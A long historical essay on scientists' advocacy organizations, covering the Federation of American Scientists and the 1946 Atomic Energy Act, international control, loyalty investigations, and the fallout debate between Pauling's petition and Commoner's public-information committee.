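# Scientists' organizations in nuclear and climate campaigns, and the comparison with AI researchers

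## What do scientists' organizations bring to a political movement?

A scientists' organization admits its members as scientists, or presents them as scientists, and takes positions on public policy. A professional society, such as the American Physical Society, also consists of scientists, but it mainly serves its discipline through meetings, journals and prizes. Since 1945, scientists' organizations have worked alongside much larger movements against nuclear weapons, for safer reactors and for action on climate change. More recently, AI researchers have signed public statements and joined campaigns about the risks of their field.

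The movements needed credibility as well as large numbers of supporters. Most people who march against a technology cannot measure its dangers, and most of the people they hope to persuade cannot check their claims, so they judge the speaker instead. Campaigners are easy to suspect because alarm helps their cause. Officials who defend the technology usually have their own experts to cite.

The physicists von Hippel and Primack (1972), in a *Science* article on what they called "public interest science", described how lopsided a public argument between officials and independent scientists could be. One of their examples was the supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that the American government was helping to develop. Its program director, William Magruder, told a congressional committee in 1970 that the government's scientific advisers saw no evidence of significant environmental harm. But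 a panel of President Nixon's own review committee had concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic boom intolerable. The administration did not release the panel's report until eight months after its completion, under pressure from a congressman. Von Hippel and Primack contrasted public arguments over technology with court cases, where both sides have lawyers and a judge who listens. In a public argument, both sides address a distracted public through the news media, where an official has the authority of his office and the independent scientist is usually unknown.

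A scientists' organization can make up part of that deficit, because its expertise can make a broader coalition's claims believable to people who would not trust the coalition alone.

Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 1945 as a membership organization with local chapters. It has worked mainly on nuclear arms. According to von Hippel and Primack, it was still the only registered lobby of scientists in 1972.

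The Pugwash Conferences grew out of the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned of nuclear war. They are named after the Nova Scotia village where the first conference brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War in 1957. Pugwash has worked mainly through private, invitation-only meetings, and its main issue has been nuclear weapons.

The sociologist Kelly Moore writes in *Disrupting Science* (2007) that the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) began in 1969 as a faculty group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Briggle, in the encyclopedia entry *Federation of American Scientists*, instead describes it as the federation's Boston chapter, which became independent when the federation dissolved its chapters in 1970. The UCS first addressed the military uses of science and soon took up the safety of nuclear reactors.

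### Four kinds of help

The most obvious contribution of scientists' organizations is technical analysis. In the dispute over the supersonic transport (SST), a National Academy of Sciences panel's report led the *New York Times* to report that sonic boom damage was "very small". The panel had meant that a single boom was unlikely to damage a particular building. Using simple calculations from government tests, Von Hippel and Primack estimated that 400 of the aircraft flying supersonically over the United States would cause damage on the order of a billion dollars a year. A campaigner without technical training might have sensed that the headline was wrong but been unable to estimate the damage.

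Scientists can also contribute analysis by asking good questions. The Colorado Committee for Environmental Information, a local group of scientists, twice publicly challenged a government agency to give the basis for its assurances. It attached a list of technical questions whose answers would let outsiders assess for themselves how safe the public was.

Access to officials depends more on who the scientists are. In the late 1960s several senior government advisers, frustrated by the Vietnam War and by their shrinking influence, began to work through the FAS. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) credits the federation's director, Jeremy Stone, with a large part in persuading the Armed Services Committees of both houses of Congress to hear witnesses against the administration's weapons proposals. Some of those witnesses had held the same offices as the officials they were contradicting,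 and few citizens' groups could have supplied such people. According to the book, the witnesses helped convince the Senate committee's chairman, John Stennis, to refuse a 1971 request to expand the Safeguard antimissile system.

Scientists can also bring press attention to a movement, though movements seem to bring attention to scientists as well. Serious opposition to the supersonic transport (SST) developed only after a few scientists, notably William Shurcliff, used press releases and advertisements to explain what its sonic booms would be like. But Shurcliff had been denouncing the plane for years before the new environmental movement adopted the SST as a symbol of what it opposed. Von Hippel and Primack found that fights over issues involving billions of dollars also needed large numbers of citizens. Their cases are limited evidence of how often this works, because both men were arguing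 for more public interest science and conceded that they could as easily have listed protests that had little effect.

Finally, scientists' organizations signal that people with something to lose believe the warning. A listener who cannot follow the argument may still see what the speaker risks by making it. *Advice and Dissent* describes some of the risks around 1970. Du Pont warned its retirees that it could cancel their pensions for activity harmful to the company. The Pentagon pushed out A. Ernest Fitzgerald, a cost analyst who had revealed overruns on a military transport plane, and he needed a ruling from the Civil Service Commission to get his job back. University scientists had more protection, but a reputation as a "controversial figure" could hurt their chances of promotion and funding. For roughly three years, the government suppressed laboratory findings that the herbicide 2,4,5-T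 caused birth defects, and none of the industrial or government scientists who knew of the findings spoke up during that time.

The risk a scientist takes by speaking out is evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't show whether the scientist is right. This evidence is weaker for some speakers than for others. A tenured physicist risks much less than a company chemist, and some scientists gain from publicity.

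A group can supply one of these kinds of help without the others. A petition with thousands of signatures may attract the press and show conviction without adding any analysis. Access and publicity can also conflict. Von Hippel and Primack wrote that most government advisers who knew officials were misleading the public kept quiet, partly because they feared losing their influence inside government. A private conference like Pugwash gives up most of its publicity so that participants can speak candidly.

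### Credibility, and what puts it at risk

Whether any of this helps depends on how far the audience believes the speaker, which researchers call perceived credibility. They usually measure it in three parts: competence (whether the speaker seems to know the subject), integrity (whether they seem honest) and goodwill (whether they seem to care about the audience's interests). The standard questionnaire, which McCroskey and Teven published in 1999, has six statements for each part. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, used a shorter version with nine statements in all and averaged the answers into a single score.

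The average can hide doubts about scientists' integrity. An audience may accept that a group of Nobel laureates understands reactors well and still think the group slants its findings to suit its politics. A movement that brings in scientists mainly for their competence may find that its opponents attack their integrity.

Scientists bring a political movement authority that depends on their seeming independent of it, but each time they speak for the movement, they give audiences some reason to doubt that independence. In experiments, the resulting loss of credibility has mostly been smaller than many scientists expect.

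Von Hippel and Primack wrote that a specialist who lends his authority to a political position *without presenting the technical arguments* casts doubt on the position and on his own scientific standing. They also worried about false alarms, which might lead people to ignore the next warning or, if believed, to rush into a foolish policy.

On this view, scientists can take sides and keep their authority as long as they show their work. *Advice and Dissent* adds that, in fairness, if an agency's spokesman may claim legitimacy from the agency's expertise, a critic may claim it from a university, a scientific society or a public interest group. The debate can then turn to the merits of each case. That seems right as a rule for debate among people who can weigh the merits, but it is less helpful for the audience described at the start, who cannot weigh them.

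### Pielke's four roles

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. offered a widely used vocabulary for the ways experts can deal with politics. A review of his work in *American Scientist* recounts an example in which a visitor from out of town asks a local where to eat.

- A *pure scientist* supplies knowledge with no regard to the decision, and gives the visitor some facts about healthy diets.
- A *science arbiter* answers factual questions and recommends no policy. Like a hotel concierge, the arbiter waits for the visitor's questions and answers them.
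- An *issue advocate* argues for a particular policy, and steers the visitor to a favorite restaurant.
- An *honest broker* sets out the range of options and leaves the choice to others, in this case by describing all the restaurants in town.

Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, treats these roles as ideal types and doubts that the pure scientist exists in real life. He thinks official committees do arbitration and honest brokering best, because any one person has biases and few people know everything relevant to a policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose rules require its reports to be neutral on policy, comes close to the kind of committee he describes.

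Scientists' organizations mostly fall under issue advocacy, since they take positions. Pielke calls advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to what he calls the stealth issue advocate, who argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. The temptation to do this is obvious for a group whose value to its allies depends on looking impartial. It can present its preferred policy as though the data required it, which works until somebody points out that other policies fit the same data.

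### Why scientists built separate organizations

Scientists who wanted to take political positions already had professional societies with offices, journals and large memberships, but the leaders of those societies generally opposed using them for this. *Advice and Dissent* reports that the leaders feared political discussion would polarize the members, politicize the discipline and discredit the supposed objectivity of science.

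Moore (1993), in *Doing good while doing science*, studied the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Scientists' Institute for Public Information, and Science for the People. She found that their founders' political commitments had come to conflict with their profession's demand for objectivity and neutrality on values. She attributes the growing conflict to three changes in the 1950s and 1960s. The political climate became more liberal, protesters began to accuse science of making war possible, and people on the left came under pressure to connect their professional lives to their politics. The new organizations allowed members to act publicly *as scientists* without committing all scientists to their views.

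In *Disrupting Science*, Moore places such groups between "purely professional" and "purely political" organizations and shows that they took very different forms. Members of the Society for Social Responsibility in Science, founded in 1949, refused to do destructive work and urged colleagues to consider doing the same. The Committee for Nuclear Information, which scientists and other citizens of St. Louis formed in 1958, gave the public facts about fallout but took no position on testing. It stayed neutral partly out of fear, because federal security investigators had targeted scientists heavily. The UCS revived this model of providing information and combined it with advocacy. Science for the People, a more radical group from the same period, rejected the model and disrupted scientific meetings.

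An established scientific body could still enter a bitter political dispute and keep its standing, as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a federation of professional societies, did over the use of herbicides in Vietnam. The association hesitated for more than three years before it sent a commission to study their effects, and the Army carried out most of its spraying during that delay. The commission's photographs and careful report then helped to end the defoliation program. According to *Advice and Dissent*, the episode brought the association nothing but credit.

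Moore thinks that by airing scientists' disagreements in public, the new groups helped to cause a lasting decline in scientists' political authority, even as scientific claims became more important in political argument. The groups' founders can hardly have intended this. Moore also lists other causes, including the growth of regulation and visible disasters such as thalidomide.

### The objection to value-free expertise

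The philosopher Heather Douglas rejects an assumption behind much of the worry about advocacy, that scientists have a neutral position to abandon. She argues against the value-free ideal, which holds that only epistemic values, those that guide a choice between theories in the pursuit of knowledge, should count when scientists characterize data and draw conclusions. Defenders of the ideal still accept that social and ethical values influence which projects scientists choose, how they may treat human subjects and what society does with the results.

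In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas bases her case against that ideal on the argument from inductive risk. Scientists have to make choices under uncertainty, and any choice may be wrong. When a government uses the research, different errors harm different people, so deciding which error to avoid more carefully requires an ethical judgment about which harm is worse. Other people have to think about the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes, and Douglas sees no good reason to exempt scientists.

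Her main example is a 1978 study of rats that received dioxin for two years. Over the following fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides of the rats' livers and disagreed about how many showed cancer. A pathologist who misses real tumors makes dioxin look safer and encourages weak rules, while one who sees tumors that are not there encourages needless regulation. Suppose that a pathologist gives a doubtful slide a probability *p* of being cancerous, that a false alarm does harm *F* and that a missed tumor does harm *M*. Calling the slide cancerous does less expected harm whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). The pathologist can estimate *p* from the slide, but not *F* or *M*. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 percent; if they are equally bad, it is 50 percent.

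Douglas argues that the pathologist would not remove the value judgment by reporting *p* and letting officials choose the threshold, because an estimate of uncertainty is itself uncertain and somebody must judge whether it is good enough to use. This part of her case seems weaker, since a scientist can report a rough range without declaring it good enough for any purpose. Her practical point is harder to answer, because real studies involve many small choices, often early ones, and nobody can carry the uncertainty from all of them through to the final result. Officials also need experts to interpret the data for them, which requires further choices of the same kind.

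Douglas still distinguishes values from evidence. In her account, values influence scientific choices without determining them, so scientists may not believe whatever suits their politics. But she undermines the idea of a science arbiter who provides facts unaffected by values. Pielke reviewed her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* in *The Myth of Objective Scientists*, and complained that she had not gone far enough because she still allowed that science could be value-free in some circumstances.

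A scientists' organization therefore cannot defend its credibility well by claiming to have no values, since an opponent who looks hard enough will find some. It would do better to say which errors it most wants to avoid and to publish its analysis, so that people with other priorities can redo it. However, Douglas's argument is about how scientists ought to reason, and an audience may still prefer an expert who appears to have no agenda.

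## How did the atomic scientists win civilian control in 1946, and why did they lose on international control?

The atomic scientists who went to Washington in 1945 were plainly not neutral experts, because the law they were fighting over would govern their own laboratories and many of them were tired of working under the Army. Within ten months they helped get Congress to create a civilian atomic agency. They failed to win international control of the bomb, which they wanted even more.

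### The May-Johnson bill

On October 3, 1945, eight weeks after Hiroshima, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had drafted. It provided for a part-time commission and a full-time administrator and deputy. *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, a history thesis (Drueding, 2004), says the commission would have had custody of all ores, plants, technical information and patents, and power over any research involving fission. The bill neither required nor barred military officers in the full-time posts, so Drueding does not think it was an open grab for military control. But scientists in Chicago expected an Army man as administrator, a Navy man as his deputy, and part-time commissioners too busy to check either.

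The secrecy penalties were severe, though accounts of them differ. Drueding gives a fine of $100,000 and ten years in prison for breaking a security rule, and $300,000 and thirty years for passing on information with intent to harm the country. The National WWII Museum, in *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, gives $100,000 or five years, while Garisto (2021), in *December 1945*, puts the fine at $10,000. Drueding found that the scientists worried even more that the bill ignored the possibility of an international agreement and barely mentioned peaceful uses. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, said a foreign scientist would conclude from it that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way."

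The scientists could respond quickly because they had formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos after the bombings. The associations had then stayed quiet for two months at the War Department's request. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had petitioned against using the bomb, brought copies of the bill to Chicago around October 9, and the association there met that evening. On October 9, May held hearings that he intended to last only one day. The witnesses supported the bill and included General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's commander.

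Most of the best-known scientists supported the bill. J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, three of the four members of the government's scientific panel, signed a telegram endorsing it on October 11. Arthur Compton, the fourth, did not sign. Drueding traces the split among the laboratories to how they handled secrecy during the war. At Chicago and Oak Ridge, security rules had kept scientists from knowing what their colleagues were doing, and they came to distrust the military. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had let scientists with clearance talk freely to each other, so more of them believed him when he said he was working to improve the bill. On October 16 Willie Higinbotham, who chaired the Los Alamos association, wrote to Chicago that his group was not yet unanimous.

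The scientists' protests got May to add a second day of hearings, on October 18. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, another Chicago physicist, testified against the bill, and Compton criticized its security provisions. Oppenheimer still wanted the bill passed, though he told a congressional committee that week that "you could do almost anything under that bill." According to the Nuclear Museum, the Chicago group also enlisted a law professor, Edward Levi. By October 31, people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. It had a small office and one secretary. Only six of the 23 delegates in Washington that November were 35 or older.

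A few thousand scientists could explain the bomb to a congressman, but only their allies could do much to affect his chances of reelection. The National WWII Museum lists the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, the Farm Bureau and a veterans' organization among the groups that backed them. Supporters formed an Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy. The laboratories kept sending representatives to Washington, who, Garisto reports, agreed to meet with senators three times a week.

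President Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November, after one of his assistants, John Snyder, gave him a critical analysis of it. A special Senate committee under Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut spent most of November and December learning nuclear physics, with the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser. McMahon introduced his own bill on December 20.

### What the McMahon Act conceded

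McMahon's bill put five civilian commissioners in charge of an Atomic Energy Commission that would control fissionable material and weapons. The bill also favored spreading scientific information, which the scientists had badly wanted. Then, in February 1946, a Washington columnist reported that the Russians were after atomic secrets. The historian Gregg Herken writes in the notes to chapter nine of *Brotherhood of the Bomb* that Groves may have been the source of the leak. According to Drueding, opponents then portrayed scientists who objected to tighter secrecy as potential spies.

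The Senate added a Military Liaison Committee with members from the War Department and the Navy. The final act made all civilian uses subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security." It also let the president order the commission to give weapons to the armed forces. The National WWII Museum concludes that the scientists still got looser restrictions on sharing knowledge. But *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry on the website The President and the Bomb, notes that last-minute changes added heavy punishments for giving away nuclear secrets. The scientists seem to have lost much of what they had campaigned for, at least on secrecy.

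Truman signed the act on August 1, 1946. During his presidency the commission kept custody of almost the entire stockpile, but under Eisenhower and his successors the military gained custody of nearly every weapon. Within a decade, "civilian control" no longer meant that civilians physically held the weapons, though the commission still ran the laboratories and built the bombs.

### How much of this was due to the scientists?

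A legal scholar writing in 1948 called the scientists "a major political factor" in the legislation. Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) is the standard history, and much later writing draws on it. It is partly an insider's account, because Smith had been assistant editor of the movement's magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Drueding relies heavily on the book but objects that it is uncritical of the people in it. For example, Smith calls Oppenheimer a helpful elder statesman to the movement, although he had repeatedly tried to quiet the angry scientists at Los Alamos. Donald Strickland, a later historian whom Garisto quotes, thought the campaign was unusual, perhaps the only sustained, organized political activity by scientists in world history. Briggle's encyclopedia entry, *Federation of American Scientists*, calls the civilian commission a major success but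 finds the federation's own impact hard to assess.

The evidence that the scientists made a difference is strongest for the delay in October. The president, the War Department and three famous physicists supported the bill, and May was trying to move it through his committee after one day of testimony. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that the committee was then "flooded with scientists' protests" and began to overhaul the bill. It is hard to see who else would have stopped it that month. Others share the credit for what happened after that. The War Department had hurt its own case by skipping the usual review at the Bureau of the Budget, McMahon was ambitious and needed an issue, and the allied organizations brought in voters. The February spy scare then showed that the scientists had little control over the final text. They were probably necessary to defeat the May-Johnson bill and one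 of several influences on the law that replaced it.

They also argued about whether they could speak as scientists. Compton, though he opposed parts of the bill, thought that activists who commented on its political side should say clearly that they spoke as citizens. Smith thought this would be difficult because nobody could say where the line between science and politics lay. But she also thought that without such a distinction, the public might lose respect for science if "scientific facts" led to opposite conclusions. In 1945 the federation had a good claim to speak for the people who had built the bomb. Briggle reports that roughly 90 percent of Manhattan Project scientists supported the federation's mission. Its claim to speak for American science as a whole was weaker, since only about 3,000 scientists, a minority, belonged to the wider movement.

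### Why international control failed

The movement summed up its program in the slogan "NO SECRET; NO DEFENSE; WORLD CONTROL!" James Franck and other Chicago scientists had proposed international control in June 1945, before the federation existed. They urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on a barren island and offer to give it up if other nations would accept effective controls.

In March 1946 a board of consultants produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report, with Oppenheimer as lead drafter. The consultants rejected international inspection as the main safeguard because they thought it would need too many inspectors, fail to attract scientists good enough for the police work, and cause constant friction with governments. They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own or run the dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. If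 a country then opened such a plant of its own, the plant's existence would be a warning to others. The scientists' expertise was most useful here, because the plan required knowing which activities could lead to a bomb.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Charles Ferguson, president of the Federation of American Scientists, explains in its *President's Message* that the Soviets wanted nuclear weapons before they accepted a plan that could leave the United States with a monopoly. The talks continued for a few years and ended in deadlock.

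The scientists knew there was no lasting secret, because other countries could do the same experiments and get the same results. They also had good technical grounds for doubting that any defense against the bomb would work. But international control followed from those two points only if rival governments would rather accept it than arm themselves, and physicists had no special knowledge of whether they would. Franck and his colleagues had claimed authority partly from their "prolonged preoccupation" with the bomb's political implications, but a diplomat could claim the same about most subjects. The point about secrecy may even have weakened the American offer, because if the Soviets could build a bomb within a few years anyway, they had less to gain from a treaty that stopped them.

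The campaign that had worked in the fall of 1945 also had no equivalent abroad, because Soviet leaders, unlike congressmen, did not have to listen to the League of Women Voters. Better-informed campaigners would probably have failed too, since professional diplomats did. The episode is therefore a weak test of the scientists' skill, though it does show the limits of their authority.

Many of the scientists changed their minds about international control. In September 1947 Oppenheimer told the National War College that the control proposals were sound, but that the conflict with the Soviet Union was destroying the basis for them. Ferguson, following the political scientist Robert Gilpin, divides the scientists of these years into three schools. One still put international control first. Another accepted a limited nuclear arsenal to contain the Soviets, often while hoping for control as well.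 The third, a group around Edward Teller and Lawrence, wanted ever more powerful weapons. The major break came in 1949 and 1950 over the hydrogen bomb. Scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission argued that not building it would show that America sincerely wanted to end the arms race. Physicists could estimate the yield of such a bomb, but their expertise didn't enable them to predict how Moscow would respond if America chose not to build one. After this the government could find eminent physicists to support either side.

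The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* continued to publish warnings for the public. Stone, who later directed the federation, described it as the movement's action arm and the *Bulletin* as its educational arm (Spencer 1995, *Jeremy Stone (FAS), 1995*). In 1947 the magazine put a clock on its cover with the hands at seven minutes to midnight, and in 1949, after the first Soviet test, it moved them to three minutes. The clock attracts attention well, but its setting is a judgment about governments as well as weapons, and there is no calculation that readers can check.

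### The loyalty investigations

Some of the scientists had been on the left before the war, and a few had been Communists. The government had tolerated this while it needed a bomb. *The Early FAS and the FBI*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes FBI files that the historian Jessica Wang and others later obtained. Informants reported on the federation's activities. The Navy sent one of its own scientists, apparently against his wishes, to join the San Francisco chapter and gather information. Willard Libby, an Atomic Energy Commission official, noticed that the federation's newsletter opposed the government on several atomic questions and asked whether the Attorney General had considered listing the federation as subversive. The FBI had already investigated and found no sign that Communists dominated it.

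The scientists also began to police themselves. According to Herken's notes, Higinbotham, who ran the Washington office, met secretly with FBI agents every week in a coffee shop and briefed them on the National Committee on Atomic Information, an allied group that the bureau suspected of Communist ties. In the summer of 1946 that committee fired its head, Daniel Melcher. Its leaders denied that the firing was political, but Drueding concludes from FBI documents that they wanted to remove any possible Communist influence. Under threat, the movement also began to issue memos requiring authors to separate political opinions from scientific facts. The rule may have been sensible, and it was close to what Compton had asked for.

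From 1947, scientists who had joined the movement or other left-wing causes found it harder to get the security clearances they needed for their work. The best-known case was that of Condon, who had taught the McMahon committee physics and now directed the National Bureau of Standards. His accusers said he associated with spies, and he struggled for years under suspicion from the House Committee on Un-American Activities. Nobody found him guilty of anything, but according to Drueding, people distrusted him for the rest of his career.

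It is difficult to say how much of this resulted from activism. Investigators went after people with left-wing associations of many kinds, and some of these scientists might have lost their clearances even if they had never lobbied Congress. Libby's question is better evidence of a link to activism, because he was bothered by the federation's disagreement with the government. The federation also surveyed scientists about clearances, which alarmed officials who thought the answers might reveal secrets, but the government eventually accepted many of its recommendations. Smith credits the federation with contributing to civil liberties generally by defending scientists' rights.

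The federation appears to have lost more members in the years after the investigations than during them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* puts membership at nearly 2,500 by 1948. Daniel Singer, its general counsel in the 1960s, recalls about 2,000 in 1958 in the federation's *FAS in the 1960s*, and Jeremy Stone gives 1,000 for 1970 in its *Revitalizing and Leading FAS*. These are round numbers, some of them from memory, and Stone had reason to remember a low starting point. If these figures are roughly right, membership fell by about a fifth in the decade of the investigations and then by half in the calmer years that followed.

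The federation became less active before its membership fell. Drueding writes that financial and political troubles had essentially shut down the movement by 1950, and the federation then worked mostly on passports, loyalty oaths, secrecy and radiation hazards. The government was also hiring more scientists as advisers, which gave ambitious ones another way to be heard. The federation had about thirty chapters in the 1950s and two by 1970. Its annual budget in 1969 was about $7,000.

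### Jeremy Stone's lobbying office

Stone, who had trained as a mathematician and worked on arms control at Harvard, became the federation's first full-time director in two decades on July 1, 1970. For five years he was its only staff member. The local chapters of scientists that had once made up the federation were gone, and critics called it "Jeremy and a telephone." In the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Interest Report* (2016), Stone agrees that he regularly got famous sponsors, the executive committee or both to sign his petitions and testimony, and says he did so for thirty years.

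The newsletter's masthead changed with him. In June 1970, the Federation of American Scientists' *CBW Report* (1970) carried a warning that its contents were not official policy unless it said so. By January 1971, the Federation of American Scientists' *ABM Rationale Shifting Again* (1971) appeared under the words "The Voice of Science on Capitol Hill." The federation made this larger claim at a time when it represented fewer scientists.

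In many ways this worked. According to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, Stone was the first witness from an outside organization when the House Armed Services Committee opened its hearings to such groups. He had four business days to prepare the 50 pages he submitted against multiple-warhead missiles, antimissile defenses and the B-1 bomber. The federation's executive committee and a weapons committee approved the text. The weapons committee included a former deputy director of the CIA and a former Pentagon official, so some of its authority came from government service and not from science. In a 1975 cable that the Federation of American Scientists (2017) quotes, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger called the federation "legitimate and prestigious" and Stone a "highly regarded lobbyist." The federation's membership also grew, to 7,000 by 1979.

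In 1979 ten of the federation's sponsors attacked Stone in the *New York Times* for discussing whether it might urge the Senate to defer the SALT treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Is the H-Bomb Secret Out?* (1979) reports a quick poll of about 100 sponsors. After the federation averaged multiple answers, 42 of 62 votes favored supporting the treaty as it stood, half of them "with dismay." Another 13 wanted promises about future agreements first, and 7 wanted deferral. The same newsletter covered a court case over a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. Weapons scientists gave opposing testimony in the case, and Stone told the judge that most of them were members of the federation.

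To the federation's credit, it published the attack on its director and referred the question to its members. But the scientists whose names he relied on held at least four different positions on SALT, and a lobbyist has to present a single position to Congress.

### From famous scientists to professional staff

By the mid-1980s the federation relied more on policy analysts, journalists and researchers than on famous scientists. Staff specialists can follow a weapons program for years, which is hard for a Nobel laureate with a laboratory to run. Members' dues paid for little of this work. In 2004 they brought in $125,000, about 4 percent of a $3 million budget, and the rest came mostly from foundations and government grants. By then the federation had a little over 2,000 members, not all of them scientists, so its staff could hardly claim to represent scientists, though they could still claim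 to do good technical work.

In 2018 the Federation of American Scientists began what it calls policy entrepreneurship, helping experts and people with "lived experience" of a problem to change policy themselves. It added two board members in September 2025 and January 2026, one of whom described it as among the country's oldest science think tanks. In the announcement, the federation said it seeks to ensure that scientific and technical expertise "have a seat at the policymaking table." This is a more modest claim than being the voice of science, and it is easier to defend because it does not depend on scientists agreeing with each other.

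The federation's policy work now extends to disease outbreaks, space debris and, more recently, AI. Its nuclear analysts still estimate the world's arsenals. They have also followed construction at a British air base that may again host American nuclear weapons, and compared photographs of the new Sentinel missile with those of its predecessor, the Minuteman. They reported that Sentinel has a thicker second stage, but that they could not tell from the photographs whether the whole missile is longer or wider.

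## Why did scientists against nuclear testing split between petitions and public information?

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its radioactive debris, or fallout, reached a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, and the boat's radioman died a few months later. In February 1955, the physicist Ralph Lapp used unclassified information to describe the likely extent of such fallout in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fall-Out* (1955), the Atomic Energy Commission released its own data soon after his article.

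Scientists who wanted the tests to stop used two strategies. Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), collected thousands of scientists' signatures on a petition demanding a test ban. Barry Commoner, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped found a committee that informed the public about fallout without recommending a policy.

Jolly (2004), in *Thresholds of uncertainty*, names two fundamental questions in the controversy: whether there was a dose of radiation below which people suffered no significant injury, and how a responsible scientist should behave in a public debate. The two strategies differed over the second question. Pauling thought scientists who knew of a danger should demand that governments end it. The St. Louis committee thought its job was to make sure the public understood the danger, and that citizens should then decide.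 Commoner helped Pauling write the petition, so the two camps were not hostile.

### Why the experts disagreed about the harm

Strontium-90, one of the most hazardous substances in fallout, behaves chemically like calcium. *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet by the Committee for Nuclear Information in St. Louis, explains that plants take up both from the soil and cows pass both into milk, which supplied about half the strontium-90 in people's diets. Children build strontium-90 into their growing bones and teeth, where it gives off radiation for years, close to the bone marrow. Enough of it can cause bone cancer or leukemia.

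In *Interview with Barry Commoner*, Commoner told Hall that the Atomic Energy Commission had expected the debris to stay in the stratosphere for years while much of its radioactivity decayed. Rain brought some of it down much sooner. Even five years in the stratosphere would have removed only about a tenth of the radioactivity from strontium-90, which takes about 29 years to lose half.

By the late 1950s the two sides were largely using the same measurements. The commission itself had recorded yearly increases of strontium-90 in soil and food. The two sides disagreed partly about how harm depends on dose. On the linear view, any dose *d*, however small, adds a risk of death of *k* × *d*, where *k* is a constant. If *N* people each receive that dose, the expected number of deaths is *N* × *k* × *d*. On the threshold view, the added risk is zero until the dose passes some level.

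Suppose, for illustration, that a year of testing gives each of 3 billion people, roughly the world's population at the time, an extra 1 in 200,000 chance of eventually dying of cancer. Few people would change their lives over a risk that small, but across the whole population it amounts to 15,000 deaths. If radiation is harmless below some threshold and everybody's dose is under it, the number of deaths is zero.

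The 1 in 200,000 figure comes from working backward from Pauling's own estimate. In November 1958, he said that each year of testing would probably kill about 15,000 people then living (Suffolk University, *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958*, 2009). He also gave a separate figure of 15,000 for unborn children. In February 1958 this was the number harmed by a year of testing, but in November it was the number sacrificed by a single large bomb.

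Pauling's biographer Tom Hager, in *The Price of Controversy*, says that both sides used the same data in their own ways and were essentially correct. Pauling added up the harm over the whole world and many generations. The Atomic Energy Commission gave the added risk to one person in one lifetime, and compared it to wearing a watch with a radium dial. Hager's judgment seems right if harm is proportional to dose. If there was a threshold below which radiation did no harm, however, Pauling's totals were wrong.

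Nobody could settle the question by counting deaths. At 1 death per 200,000 people, the American share would have been about 900 deaths, spread over decades and hidden among a far larger number of ordinary cancers. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, was correct that no clear statistics proved the damage, but such statistics would not have existed even if Pauling's estimate was exactly right.

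### Pauling's petition and Teller's reply

Pauling wrote the appeal on May 15, 1957, with Commoner and Edward Condon, the physicist who had advised Senator McMahon's committee in 1945. In a letter asking a colleague to sign, Pauling (1957) wrote, "No organization was involved." According to his account for the Academy of Achievement, the three men mailed copies to about 25 scientists they knew, who all signed. Pauling, his wife Ava Helen and people from his laboratory then sent out hundreds more copies with the first signers' names on them. The National Library of Medicine says more than 2,000 American scientists responded within ten days.

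The appeal said that scientists knew the dangers and so had a special responsibility to make them known. It called for an international agreement to stop all nuclear tests, as a first step toward disarmament. Pauling presented it to the United Nations on January 15, 1958, with 9,235 signatures, and the total later reached 11,021, from 49 countries.

President Eisenhower complained about scientists who seemed "out of their own field of competence." The complaint had some basis. *University Professors Sign Petition Seeking End*, a student newspaper's report from January 1958, lists four Harvard signers: a physicist, an astronomer, a biologist and a mathematician. The biologist, Kenneth Thimann, said that other countries could readily observe any violation of a ban, but detecting violations was a question for seismologists and weapons experts. Allison (1960), in *Outspoken Scientist*, a profile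 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found very few outstanding scientists with knowledge of the dangers among the petition's 11,000 signers. She also reported that some of Pauling's colleagues considered mass petitions useless.

Pauling could answer that the petition was meant to show governments that a great many scientists, including 37 Nobel laureates, considered testing wrong, not to serve as a technical report. It did show them this, and it made the front page of the *New York Times*, while a careful paper on bone cancer would have done neither.

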